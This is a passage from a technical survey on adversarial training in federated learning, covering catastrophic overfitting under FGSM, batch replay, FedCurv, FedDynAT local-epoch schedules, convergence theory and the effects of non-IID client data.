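The two models with 0.00% robust accuracy are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, often within one epoch. Clean accuracy barely drops, and accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. If the server tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack, the model would seem to be improving.

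A single gradient step finds a harmful change only if the loss rises fairly steadily along the step. Training lowers the loss at the end of the step, and the network can achieve this by making the loss low at the end point but high at points in between. *SORA*, a 2026 paper on single-step training, tested a collapsed model that had trained at 8/255 and found that FGSM did much more damage with a change of 2/255 than with one of 6/255. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had reported a similar effect, in which networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

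A random start helps because it varies where the step ends. A step of 16/255 removes that benefit because it moves every pixel to the edge of the allowed range, wherever it started. In tests by Wong and colleagues, step sizes above 11/255 led to collapse.

Chance also affects whether training succeeds. An older variant with a more restricted random start averaged 34.58% robust accuracy on MNIST over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs presumably worked and others failed completely. With a uniform random start and a full step, the average was 86.21% and the standard deviation 0.75 points. Researchers with pooled data can repeat a failed run, but a federation may have no client visits left to do so.

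The safeguard that needs the least computation is to test for the collapse during training and stop when it appears. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped at the first sudden drop in accuracy under that attack. The model trained with attacks that started from the original image then kept 38.86% robust accuracy instead of none, though its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

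Clients could run the same test. For a phone with 20 batches of ten images, attacking one batch adds about an eighth to the computation in an FGSM epoch. Ten images are too few for a reliable estimate, but 100 phones would test 1,000, and a fall in robust accuracy from 40% to almost zero would be obvious even if privacy noise had a standard deviation of 5 points. The server could then go back to the last good model, although it would lose the training from visits made since.

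*SORA* describes an earlier warning sign, called PertAlign. It is the cosine similarity between two input gradients, one at the random starting point and one at the adversarial image:

$$\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)\right)$$

Here x′ is the image after the random start and δ is the step. A value near 1 means the two gradients point the same way, so a single step is still a reasonable attack. A fall towards zero means the loss surface has become curved. PertAlign takes almost no extra computation, because training already needs the first gradient to build the attack and can get the second while updating the weights. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

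The training method in *SORA* uses a related measure to shorten the step when the surface bends. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p the signs of its entries, and g′ the gradient at the adversarial image. The method keeps a running average v of

$$\frac{p^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

which equals 1 if the gradient doesn't change along the step. The largest step for the next batch is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

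and each pixel gets its own random step between zero and α\*. If v falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for instance, α₀/(1 − v) falls from 10α₀ to 2α₀. *SORA* reports that this consistently prevented collapse on varied datasets and networks with one fixed group of settings. That would be valuable in a federation, where tuning is difficult. But v has to carry over from batch to batch, and a phone's turn may last only 20 batches. A federated version would probably need clients to return v with their weights so that the server could average it and send it out again.

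*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) uses FGSM on clients to save computation. It trains models for brain-computer interfaces, which translate electrical signals from the scalp into commands. Each client holds one person's recordings, and the model has to work for a new person without calibration. There were 7 to 13 clients, depending on the dataset. Half of them trained in each of 100 rounds, for two local epochs per round, which comes to about 100 passes over each recording.

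Their FGSM has no random start. That version failed on CIFAR-10, but here it gave some robustness to white-box attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. The perturbation was only 0.03 times the signal's standard deviation, and small perturbations are less likely to cause collapse.

Jia and colleagues combine FGSM with two other techniques. One normalises signals using the statistics of each batch, which reduces differences between people. The other trains the model to withstand small changes to its own weights, and with it each update takes about three computations. The table gives scores, averaged over the classes, for a task with six imagined movements, where guessing would score 16.7%.

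| Training | Clean | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.53% | 10.28% |
| With FGSM only | 26.11% | 20.27% |
| With FGSM and batch normalisation | 40.71% | 25.04% |
| With all three | 41.86% | 27.75% |

Training with FGSM alone doubled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on clean signals by nine points. The normalisation more than recovered that loss, so it contributed as much to the final model as the adversarial training did. The comparison does not include the same system trained with PGD, so it is unclear how much robustness was lost by using FGSM to save computation.

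### Replaying each batch

Batch replay makes several updates each time training reaches a batch. An ordinary update already backpropagates through the whole network to find the gradient for the weights, and continuing to the input gives the gradient for the pixels with little extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues use both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation together, and repeat this m times on the same batch. The perturbation grows stronger with each repeat, as in PGD, but the model also changes between repeats. The next batch starts from the perturbation left by the last one.

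They called the method "free" because dividing the number of epochs by m kept the total computation close to that of ordinary training. Replay therefore also reduced the number of visits to each image. If the runs had the 205 epochs that Wong and colleagues give for this method, each CIFAR-10 image was visited roughly as many times as shown below. Robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

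| Training | Visits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, m = 2 | 103 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Replay, m = 4 | 51 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Replay, m = 8 | 26 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Replay, m = 10 | 21 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 205 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats, replay matched PGD-7's robustness with an eighth of the visits. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) obtained nearly the same result with a similar network, at 85.87% clean and 46.13% robust accuracy. But replay's advantage is smaller than it looks, because with a better learning-rate schedule PGD-7 also needs only about ten visits to reach 45% robust accuracy.

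The most relevant test for a phone is on ImageNet, where Wong and colleagues cut replay to as few as five visits per image. All the models below were trained and attacked with a perturbation bound of 4/255.

| Method | Visits | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, m = 3 | 5 | 22.25% |
| Replay, m = 3 | 10 | 27.81% |
| FGSM with a random start | 15 | 30.18% |
| Replay, m = 4 | 23 | 31.08% |

Five visits gave almost three-quarters of the robustness of the 15-visit FGSM model with half the computation, since 15 replays take 15 computations per image and 15 FGSM epochs take 30. Returns diminish quickly after five visits. Wong and colleagues didn't tune replay for such short runs, so tuning may improve its results. But ImageNet has over a million training images, and five visits to a pooled dataset of that size still allow many thousands of well-mixed updates.

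On a client, the classes are less well mixed across updates. Shafahi and colleagues warn that the model may forget other classes while it trains repeatedly on one batch. They also found that clean accuracy fell drastically at large values of m, even without adversarial examples. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that a classifier may overfit if replay keeps training it on one category. Under strong label skew, this could happen on every client. A phone with 20 batches from a single class would make 160 updates towards that class at m = 8, compared with 20 under PGD.

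*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that replay and single-step training, as first published, both assume an ℓ∞ bound on the attack. Taking the sign of the gradient moves every pixel by the same amount, which suits that norm, but an ℓ2 bound needs a different step.

### Mixing clean and adversarial examples on FE-MNIST

Clients can also perturb only part of each batch. An early recipe, from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, replaces some of the clean images with adversarial versions and sets their weight in the loss. The model still trains on clean inputs, and the attack takes less computation. In the FE-MNIST experiment, whether training worked at all depended on the mix of clean and adversarial examples.

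That run by Zizzo and colleagues used three users per round, about two passes per image, characters from 62 classes and a learning rate of 0.004. The attack was PGD with a bound of 0.3 and up to 40 steps of 0.01, settings borrowed from standard practice on MNIST.

Training failed to converge when clients perturbed half or all of each batch from the start. Perturbing only 10% for the first 200 rounds fixed this. For the rest of the run, the researchers tried shares from 50% to 90% and found that 80% worked best.

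| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no adversarial examples | 0.00% | 82.61% |
| Federated, 10% then 50% | 27.68% | 74.81% |
| Federated, 10% then 80% | 33.69% | 72.28% |
| Centralised adversarial training | 37.21% | 82.11% |

The initial failure more likely came from using a strong attack on an untrained network than from the small number of passes, since the centralised model had the same trouble with shares of 50% and 100% and also needed to start at 10%. The model needed to learn the task a little before being trained on the full attack, as in the CIFAR-10 runs where Ding and colleagues had to raise a large bound gradually.

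After about two passes over the data, the best federated model was within 3.5 points of the centralised one on robust accuracy but almost ten points behind on clean accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of few passes, because the centralised model also had pooled data and a different optimiser, Adam. Zizzo and colleagues also don't say how many passes the centralised model made. All their FE-MNIST models lost much of their robust accuracy under a stronger attack.

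The attack required a lot of computation for a method meant for phones. With 40 steps, an update takes 5 computations at a share of 10% and 33 at a share of 80%. The whole run averages about 31 times the computation of ordinary training. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with FGSM or replay, which would show whether an attack that needs less computation works at such low exposure.

The result was sensitive to several settings. Moving the switch from round 200 to round 400 slowed convergence significantly. The choice of second share alone changed robust accuracy by six points. Larger batches also slowed convergence, perhaps because they leave fewer updates per turn. A client with 200 images makes 20 updates with batches of 10 but four with batches of 50.

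A simulation can search for good settings by restarting with the same users, but in a real federation every trial uses up visits to users, as it does in a search for ε. Zizzo and colleagues say that such careful tuning isn't feasible in every federated system, because the data aren't readily accessible.

The settings are also unlikely to transfer directly. Round 200 came after 600 client turns in their run, but a system with 1,000 phones per round passes that number in its first round. An engineer could instead raise the adversarial share when clean accuracy, which many federations already measure, reaches a chosen level. That rule is untested, but it follows from the likely reason for the failure. If each phone trained only once, the phones used in the first 8% of the run would still train on mostly clean images.

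### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model could replace those first rounds. The server would train it on public data, with no limit on the number of passes, and clients would only adapt it. In robust pretraining, the server trains the model adversarially, so it already resists attacks when clients receive it. Ordinary pretraining gives clients a model that recognises images well but has little robustness. Meta-learning similarly trains a starting point that can adapt in a few steps.

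Two recent federated methods start from pretrained models, but both use ordinary pretraining. *FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it with text descriptions. Clients leave CLIP's weights unchanged. They train only a text prompt, which is a short series of learned vectors added to the class names, and a small generator that turns the text prompt into a similar prompt for the image side.

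Each client in the main experiments had ten classes that no other client had. Local attacks therefore reflected only those ten classes, while the global model had to defend every client's classes. To narrow this gap, the server averages part of the clients' prompts into a summary of all the classes that guides the generator. Adding the summary raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.83 points over 11 datasets.

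In *FedAPT*, clients had between 1 and 16 images per class and trained with a three-step PGD attack at 1/255, which takes about four gradient computations per update. *FedAPT* beat the competing prompt-tuning methods on robust accuracy by an average of 4.62 points with one image per class, 11.49 with four and 8.96 with sixteen. After training on eight images per class from ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 28.36% under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255, compared with 19.60% for the best competitor. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, these fell to 15.63% and 4.44%.

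These experiments used few images but made many passes over each. All the clients took part in about 30 rounds of one local epoch, so a client with one image per class went through its ten images about 30 times. A phone network is the opposite, with a great many images and very few passes over each. *FedAPT* also lost its advantage over other methods when every client had all 1,000 classes, which suggests that it mainly helps with label skew.

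*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapts vision transformers, a common type of image network, after ordinary pretraining on ImageNet. Clients freeze the original weights and add a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, and clients train only one of them. The medium-sized network then has about 1 million trainable weights instead of 85 million. The server combines the corrections, but each client keeps its own final classification layer. After adversarial training, each client trains a few selected layers on clean data to regain clean accuracy.

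In the main experiments, 15 clients each ran five local epochs per round, for 30 rounds with the smallest network and 50 with the larger two. If every client took part in every round, as the published algorithm specifies, each image was used in 150 or 250 passes. On CIFAR-10, the medium-sized network reached 60.83% clean accuracy and 57.52% under PGD, averaged over clients, each evaluated on its own test data. FedAvg with ordinary PGD training reached 39.25% and 42.50%.

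The baseline's higher accuracy under attack is a warning about these numbers. Worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so the attack was evidently far from the worst case for that model, and Qi and colleagues give no perturbation bound with which to compare their results to others. Their tests of different attack lengths are still informative about cost:

| PGD steps in training | Computations per update | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
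|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 61.54% | 50.66% |
| 5 | 6 | 61.83% | 54.59% |
| 10 | 11 | 60.83% | 57.52% |
| 15 | 16 | 57.37% | 59.12% |

Going from three steps to five added two computations and gained almost four points. Going from five to ten gained another three points. On the other three datasets, using 20 steps instead of three gained only two or three points, so a client with little computing power could reasonably stop at three or five.

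Training only a small correction reduces communication time by a much larger proportion than computation time. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in self-driving cars, *Lorica* reduced upload time for the medium-sized network from 13.8 seconds to 0.7. The time per training epoch fell only from about 1,130 seconds to 800, because the attack still has to run through the whole network. At that speed, 250 epochs would take about 56 hours.

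Neither method shows that ordinary pretraining removes the need for many passes. Ordinary pretraining reduces what clients have to send and, in *FedAPT*, how many images they need, but the clients still have to make the model robust. Robust pretraining would move most of that work to the server, and it need not take much compute. The ImageNet model that Wong and colleagues trained in 12 hours had 43.43% robust accuracy at 2/255, much better than *FedAPT* achieved at half that bound, though it trained on all of ImageNet rather than eight images per class.

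The result would depend on the public data resembling the clients' data, as it does when ε is chosen on a public proxy. Fine-tuning can also weaken the robustness from pretraining. When Qi and colleagues gave robustness less weight in choosing which layers to retrain on clean data, accuracy under PGD fell from 57.52% to 51.35%, while clean accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

A direct test would be to take a robustly pretrained model, let clients train it for one or two passes over their data, and compare its robustness before and after. If the client training added little, nearly all of the model's robustness would come from the server's public data.

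## Setting the number of local epochs

Raising the number of local epochs, E, lets each client do more adversarial training per message. One round of 20 local epochs makes as many passes over the data as 20 rounds of one epoch, but each client sends its model once instead of 20 times.

More local epochs increase client drift, which adversarial training makes worse because each client attacks its own copy of the model. As that copy fits the local data more closely, the adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that other clients' copies may not have, and training on them moves the copy further from the others.

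### More epochs help early and hurt later

Shah and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2021. They divided CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-Balanced, a set of handwritten letters and digits, among 2, 5 or 10 clients, all of which trained in every round. With five clients, each client held 92% of the CIFAR-10 images in each of two classes and 2% of the images in each of the other eight. The EMNIST split was more uneven, at 99.6% and 0.1%. Clients trained against ten-step PGD at a constant learning rate.

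Network-in-Network, a small convolutional network that five clients trained on CIFAR-10, needed about 800 rounds with one local epoch. With more local epochs, robust accuracy rose much faster and came close to the one-epoch result, but then fell significantly as training continued. After 50 rounds, it was 27.8% with 20 local epochs and 24.5% with 50, compared with 36% at the end of the one-epoch run.

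Monitoring clean accuracy alone would have revealed little of the drop in robustness. With 20 local epochs, clean accuracy was 67.1% after 50 rounds, almost the same as the 67.5% that the one-epoch run eventually reached, but robust accuracy was eight points lower.

Shah and colleagues explain the late drop by citing studies of centralised training, in which the adversarial examples from the last phase mattered most to the final model. On this explanation, drift does little harm early in training, when the model is still learning basic features, and a lot near the end.

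Ordinary federated training has a similar trade-off. *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2021) reports that training progresses slowly with one local epoch and that accuracy falls with too many. In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026), the number of local epochs hardly mattered with IID data, where accuracy stayed around 99%, but had an irregular effect with non-IID data.

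When the number of rounds is fixed, a run with more local epochs also makes more passes over the data, so comparisons mix the effects of averaging less often and training for longer. *C2A* (2024) separated them by holding the product of epochs and rounds constant. More local epochs still gave worse accuracy, though this was again ordinary training. Shah and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the same comparison for adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 36% after 800 passes with averaging after every pass, and 27.8% after 1,000 passes with averaging after every 20.

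The evidence from smaller changes in E is less clear. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* compared one local epoch with three over 200 rounds on CIFAR-10. Its clients had label skew but also shared a pool of images, which should limit drift.

| Clients | Local epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
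| 5 | 1 | 72.07% | 56.24% | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 81.27% | 54.66% | 65% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.59% | 51.42% | 78% |
| 10 | 3 | 78.56% | 55.53% | 68% |

Three epochs clearly improved clean accuracy. The PGD results suggest a loss of robustness, but they are not credible as worst-case figures. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as single-step FGSM, yet in the third row accuracy is higher under PGD than on clean images. Under FGSM, the extra epochs lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with five clients and raised it by four points with ten.

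### Measuring how far models drift

To check whether drift caused the losses, Shah and colleagues used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which compares what two networks have learned. It takes the outputs of every neuron in a layer over the same set of images, keeps the main patterns in each network's outputs, and measures how well the two sets of patterns match. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the networks have the same features, even if those features are in different neurons.

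In a comparison of two of the five clients' models, the first four of the network's nine convolutional layers stayed similar, and most of the drift was in later layers. Models trained for 50 local epochs differed more than models trained for 20. At 50 epochs, adversarially trained models differed more than ordinarily trained ones, which supports the idea that local attacks add to drift. However, one pair of clients is a small sample, and the similarity scores don't measure how much drift a federation can tolerate.

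A simpler measure is the straight-line distance between a client's weights and the average. Zhu and colleagues found that this distance grew with the perturbation bound, so an engineer who raises ε may have to lower E. Either measure normally requires the server to see individual client models. Many systems prevent that with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the clients' updates.

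### Penalising drift with FedCurv

If drift is the problem, one remedy is to let clients train for many epochs but discourage them from changing weights that matter to others. Shoham, Avidor and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, proposed a method called FedCurv that does this. They adapted it from elastic weight consolidation, a technique that helps a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. Client k minimises

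$$L_k(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{j \ne k} \sum_i F_{j,i}\,(\theta_i - \hat\theta_{j,i})^2$$

where L_k is the client's own loss, θ̂_j is the model that client j returned in the previous round, and i runs over the weights. F_{j,i} is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how strongly client j's predictions depend on weight i. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If F is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, moving either by 0.2 adds 0.4λ or 0.004λ to the loss, so the client will mostly change the weight that client j doesn't need.

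The formula seems to require every client's model and Fisher values, but expanding the square shows that two totals are enough:

$$u = \sum_j F_j, \qquad v = \sum_j F_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

Each client sends its own F and Fθ̂ along with its model. The server sends back the totals, and the client subtracts its own share. Every message therefore contains three lists of numbers, each the size of the model, instead of one. *Acceleration of Federated Learning with Alleviated Forgetting in Local Training* (2022) puts the amount of communication at 2.5 times that of FedAvg. Shoham and colleagues argue that the extra lists add no significant privacy risk, since they summarise a client's whole dataset as model updates do. They also argue that secure aggregation should work on these lists.

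One experiment compared FedCurv with FedAvg, using ordinary training on 96 simulated devices that each had handwritten digits from at most two classes. With 50 local epochs, FedCurv reached 90% accuracy in 9 rounds, while FedAvg took 30. With 10 local epochs, the gap narrowed, as FedCurv took 35 rounds and FedAvg took 51.

Shah and colleagues added the penalty to adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy after 50 rounds. VGG-9 is a second convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

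| Network or dataset | Clients | Local epochs | Plain averaging | FedCurv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network | 5 | 20 | 27.8% | 31% |
| Network-in-Network | 5 | 50 | 24.5% | 32% |
| Network-in-Network | 10 | 50 | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| VGG-9 | 2 | 20 | 26.7% | 30.5% |
| VGG-9 | 5 | 20 | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| VGG-9 | 10 | 20 | 29% | 28.3% |
| EMNIST | 5 | 20 | 47% | 50.4% |

The penalty helped Network-in-Network most at 50 local epochs, where plain averaging did worst. For VGG-9 at 20 epochs, it added almost four points with two clients but nothing with five or ten. The penalty also needs tuning. With two clients and 20 local epochs, the researchers chose λ = 5 for both CIFAR-10 networks but 0.01 for EMNIST, and they raised it as the number of epochs or clients grew. A federation that lacks the resources for trial runs would struggle to choose λ, because the right value can differ by a factor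 of 500 between datasets.

### Starting with many epochs and ending with few

Long local training helps early and hurts late, which is why FedDynAT lowers E during the run. Shah and colleagues combined the FedCurv penalty with the schedule

$$E_t = \left\lceil E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F \rfloor} \right\rceil$$

where t is the round, counted from zero, E₀ is the starting number of epochs, and the server multiplies E by γ every F rounds. The outer brackets here mean rounding up. The published formula leaves the direction unclear, but rounding down cannot be right. One of their schedules starts at 50 epochs and halves every five rounds, so it would reach 50/64, or zero epochs, at round 30, and training would stop.

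With 16 epochs at the start, halving every ten rounds, a 50-round run goes as follows:

| Rounds | Local epochs | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 16 | 160 |
| 10–19 | 8 | 80 |
| 20–29 | 4 | 40 |
| 30–39 | 2 | 20 |
| 40–49 | 1 | 10 |

A client that joins every round makes 310 passes, compared with 800 at a constant 16 epochs. The schedule therefore cuts local computation by more than 60%, and it also limits late drift.

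The researchers compared FedDynAT with fixed values of E and with the same kind of schedule under plain averaging. These are the robust accuracies for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10:

| Clients | Rounds | Fixed E, plain averaging | Fixed E, FedCurv | Schedule, plain averaging | FedDynAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 38.5% | 37.8% | 34.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 100 | 38% | 37.5% | 35.3% | 38% |
| 5 | 50 | 27.8% | 31% | 34.8% | 35.3% |
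| 5 | 100 | 35% | 35.2% | 35% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 50 | 25.4% | 30.7% | 30% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 25.4% | 30.7% | 31.4% | 33.3% |

FedDynAT brought no gain with two clients. With five clients, it beat the fixed-E baseline by 7.5 points after 50 rounds, and the schedule alone accounted for seven of those points. After 100 rounds, FedDynAT's advantage shrank to less than a point. It stayed well ahead after both 50 and 100 rounds only with ten clients. On EMNIST, the schedule did about as well without the penalty, reaching 59% under plain averaging and 58.3% in FedDynAT with five clients and 50 rounds.

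The fixed-E baselines may be weaker than necessary, because the researchers tried 1, 5 and 20 local epochs and reported the value with the best clean accuracy. The 20-epoch run showed that clean accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. A stronger baseline would use a fixed E and stop training when robust accuracy peaks.

FedDynAT also saves less in data sent than in rounds. With five clients, it needed an eighth as many rounds as training with one local epoch to reach about the same robust accuracy. But if each FedDynAT message is 2.5 to 3 times as large, total traffic falls only by a factor of about three. The schedule with plain averaging reached 35% robust accuracy in the same 100 rounds and keeps the full eightfold saving. A small group of hospitals should probably try the schedule with plain averaging first, and add the penalty only if robust accuracy still falls late in the run.

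### Clients that take part only once or twice

FedDynAT assumes that the same clients return. In the experiments, every client trained in both the early rounds, which had many local epochs, and the later rounds, which had few, so its data helped shape the final model even if its early training had drifted. A phone that joins only one round trains just for the number of local epochs scheduled for that round.

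Suppose a system runs the 16-epoch schedule above with new phones in every round. The phones in the first ten rounds are a fifth of the participants but make just over half of all passes. With ten-step PGD, each of them does 176 forward-backward computations per image, compared with 11 for a phone in the last ten rounds. Yet the early phones' adversarial examples target a model that has had little training. If phones in one region tend to train first because they are charging at night, the schedule treats that region's data differently from other regions' data.

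The schedule also cannot lower the number of local epochs if clients start at one. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2022) raise this objection in *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, noting that one epoch is the recommended setting when clients' data differ greatly.

Values of E from the CIFAR-10 experiments may not carry over to phones, because an epoch on a phone is much shorter. With five clients, each client in those experiments had about 10,000 images and used batches of 32, so one local epoch took 313 update steps. A phone with 200 images and batches of ten takes 20 steps per epoch and would need nearly 16 epochs to match that. It could therefore train for several epochs and still take fewer steps between averages than the most cautious setting in the experiments. Its model may drift faster per step, though, because it trains repeatedly on the same 200 images. A simulation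 that draws new clients each round and varies the number of local steps would show how many are safe, which the published experiments cannot do because they used a fixed group of 2 to 10 clients.

### What the theory adds

Li, Song and Yang (2022), in *Federated Adversarial Learning*, proved that federated adversarial training can converge even when clients take many local steps on unlike data. For any target loss τ between 0 and 1, a wide enough network trained for enough rounds T will, with high probability, satisfy

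$$\min_{t \le T} L_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta_t) \le \tau$$

where L_𝒜 is the global model's average loss on the adversarial examples that clients generate from their training data. The proof makes no assumption about how those data are distributed among clients, but it does require that

- the network has two layers, and training changes only the hidden layer;
- every client joins every round, and each local step uses all of its data;
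- the attack has an ℓ2 bound ρ, and training examples are at least δ apart, with δ greater than 2ρ;
- the local learning rate is 1/K, where K is the number of local steps.

These conditions rule out deep networks, small batches and sampled clients. The required width is also very large. It is a polynomial in (n/τ)^{1/γ}, where n is the number of training examples, τ is the target loss and γ is at most δ(δ − 2ρ). The proof takes δ below 1/2, so γ is below 1/4 and the exponent 1/γ is above 4. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and a target loss of 0.1, (n/τ)^{1/γ} is more than 500,000⁴, or about 6 × 10²².

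The learning rate matters most for choosing E. The theorem holds for any number of local steps, but a client that takes four times as many steps must make each one a quarter as large, so it moves no further in total. Shah and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so their clients could move further with every added epoch. The theorem also concerns training loss in the best round, so it doesn't rule out a later fall in robust accuracy on test images.

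To illustrate the role of separation, Li and colleagues trained a small network on sets of artificial two-dimensional points divided among four clients. Adversarial training converged faster when the points were further apart, and it needed a smaller learning rate to avoid diverging on the set where they were closest together. Ordinary federated training converged by about round 40 on every set.

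Zhu and colleagues derived an error bound in which the number of local steps appears directly. Writing H for that number, one of the terms is

$$8(H-1)^2\,\varsigma^2$$

where ς² is a limit on the average squared size of the gradients. The term is zero if the server averages after every step, and it is 100 times larger at 11 steps than at two. The full bound still shrinks as training continues, provided the learning rate declines. But the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. The result explains why drift can grow quickly with local work but can't give a safe number of epochs.

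More recent work relaxes some assumptions but adds others. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) analyses several local steps per round, but it replaces the real objective with a surrogate whose gradient can be zero only at its minimum. *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) studies the gap between training and test loss rather than convergence. Its upper limits on that gap grow with the number of rounds, the perturbation bound and the differences between clients. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Federated Adversarial Learning* also finds that stronger attacks can widen the gap, but its upper limit for training with a smoothed loss doesn't depend on attack strength.

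One of the limits in the 2024 analysis also requires a learning rate that falls as rounds pass and as local steps increase. This suggests testing a fixed E with a learning rate that falls over time, which Shah and colleagues did not do. If that prevented the late fall in robustness, every phone could do the same amount of work whenever its turn came. Phones used in early rounds would still influence the model more, because their steps would be larger.

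## Training when clients' data differ

Doing less local work per round limits how far clients' models drift apart, but the clients still hold different data. Shah and colleagues measured how this difference affects accuracy by training three networks on pooled data, on IID data split among five clients, and on non-IID data split among five clients, with one local epoch per round. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

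| Network and dataset | Pooled | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 75%, 42% | 74.5%, 42% | 67%, 36% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 75%, 44% | 75%, 44% | 68.5%, 36% |
| Small convolutional network, EMNIST | 84.5%, 72% | 84%, 72% | 84%, 58% |

Robust accuracy barely fell when the data were divided at random, but it fell by 6 to 14 points when clients' data differed. The EMNIST result is the most worrying, because robust accuracy dropped from 72% to 58% while clean accuracy stayed at 84%.

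Ordinary federated training also loses clean accuracy when clients' data differ. With Network-in-Network, it lost 8.5 points between IID and non-IID clients, slightly more than adversarial training did. So adversarial training doesn't always make this loss worse, but differing data can also reduce the robustness gained from adversarial training.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how the experimenters divide the data. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* used 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. In its main CIFAR-10 comparison, the clean accuracy of plain federated adversarial training fell from 58.75% on IID data to 15.27% on non-IID data, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 22.09% to 8.63%. With ten classes, 15% is little better than guessing. In another comparison in the same paper, the same method reached 46.84% clean accuracy on non-IID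 CIFAR-10, presumably with a milder split.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, published in December 2025, reports the most extreme case. When each of ten clients held a single class, the global model had 10.97% clean accuracy after 100 rounds. With two classes per client and three local epochs instead of one, it reached 57.82%.

### How local attacks add to the differences

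Each client attacks its own copy of the model, which is biased towards that client's data. Suppose one client has mostly cat images and another has mostly dog images. After a few batches, the first client's model predicts "cat" too readily, which misplaces its boundary between the two classes. PGD searches for images that cross this boundary, and training then adjusts the model to classify them correctly. The second client does the same with a boundary misplaced in the opposite direction. When the server averages the two models, it produces a third boundary, which neither client has attacked during training.

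Zhu and colleagues illustrated this with two clients, each training a small network on artificial points in two dimensions. Adversarial training fitted a client's decision boundary more closely to its own points than ordinary training did. Networks take longer to fit adversarial examples than clean ones, and *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* suggests that this also leaves classes with few examples further behind. On a randomly chosen client, both clean and robust accuracy were lower for rare classes than for common ones.

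The generalisation analysis by Ding and colleagues (a different group from the developers of MMA training) puts a limit on how far a client's gradient can differ from the federation's:

$$\|\nabla R_i(\theta)-\nabla R(\theta)\| \le (2\rho L_z + 6L)\,D_i$$

Here R_i is client i's expected loss under attack, and R is the average of these losses over all clients. The left side therefore measures how much the change in weights that would help client i differs from the change that would help everyone. On the right side,

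- ρ is the perturbation bound, written ε elsewhere;
- L_z limits how fast the gradient changes as the input changes;
- L limits how fast the loss changes as the weights change;
- D_i is the largest of three distances: between client i's clean data and the federation's clean data, between client i's clean and adversarial data, and between the federation's clean and adversarial data.

Each distance is a total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1. With no attack, ρ is zero and D_i measures only the ordinary difference between clients' data. A larger ρ raises the limit directly and may also raise D_i.

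This is an upper limit, and the true difference may be much smaller. If every client had the same distribution, the left side would be zero, but the right side would not, because an attack still separates clean data from adversarial data. Total variation also does not depend on how far images move. Changing every image in a set by one brightness level can raise the distance to its maximum of 1. So the formula shows that stronger attacks allow more disagreement, but it does not show how much to expect. More direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who measured growing client drift as they raised the training bound.

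Ding and colleagues recommend randomised smoothing on the clients. At each step, a client makes Q copies of its weights, adds small random changes to each, and averages the adversarial gradients computed at these copies. In their upper bound on the gap between training and test loss, the term for differences between clients then grows with the cube root of (ρ + 1)D, where D is the largest D_i. With a surrogate loss, the term grows in direct proportion to (ρ + 1)D.

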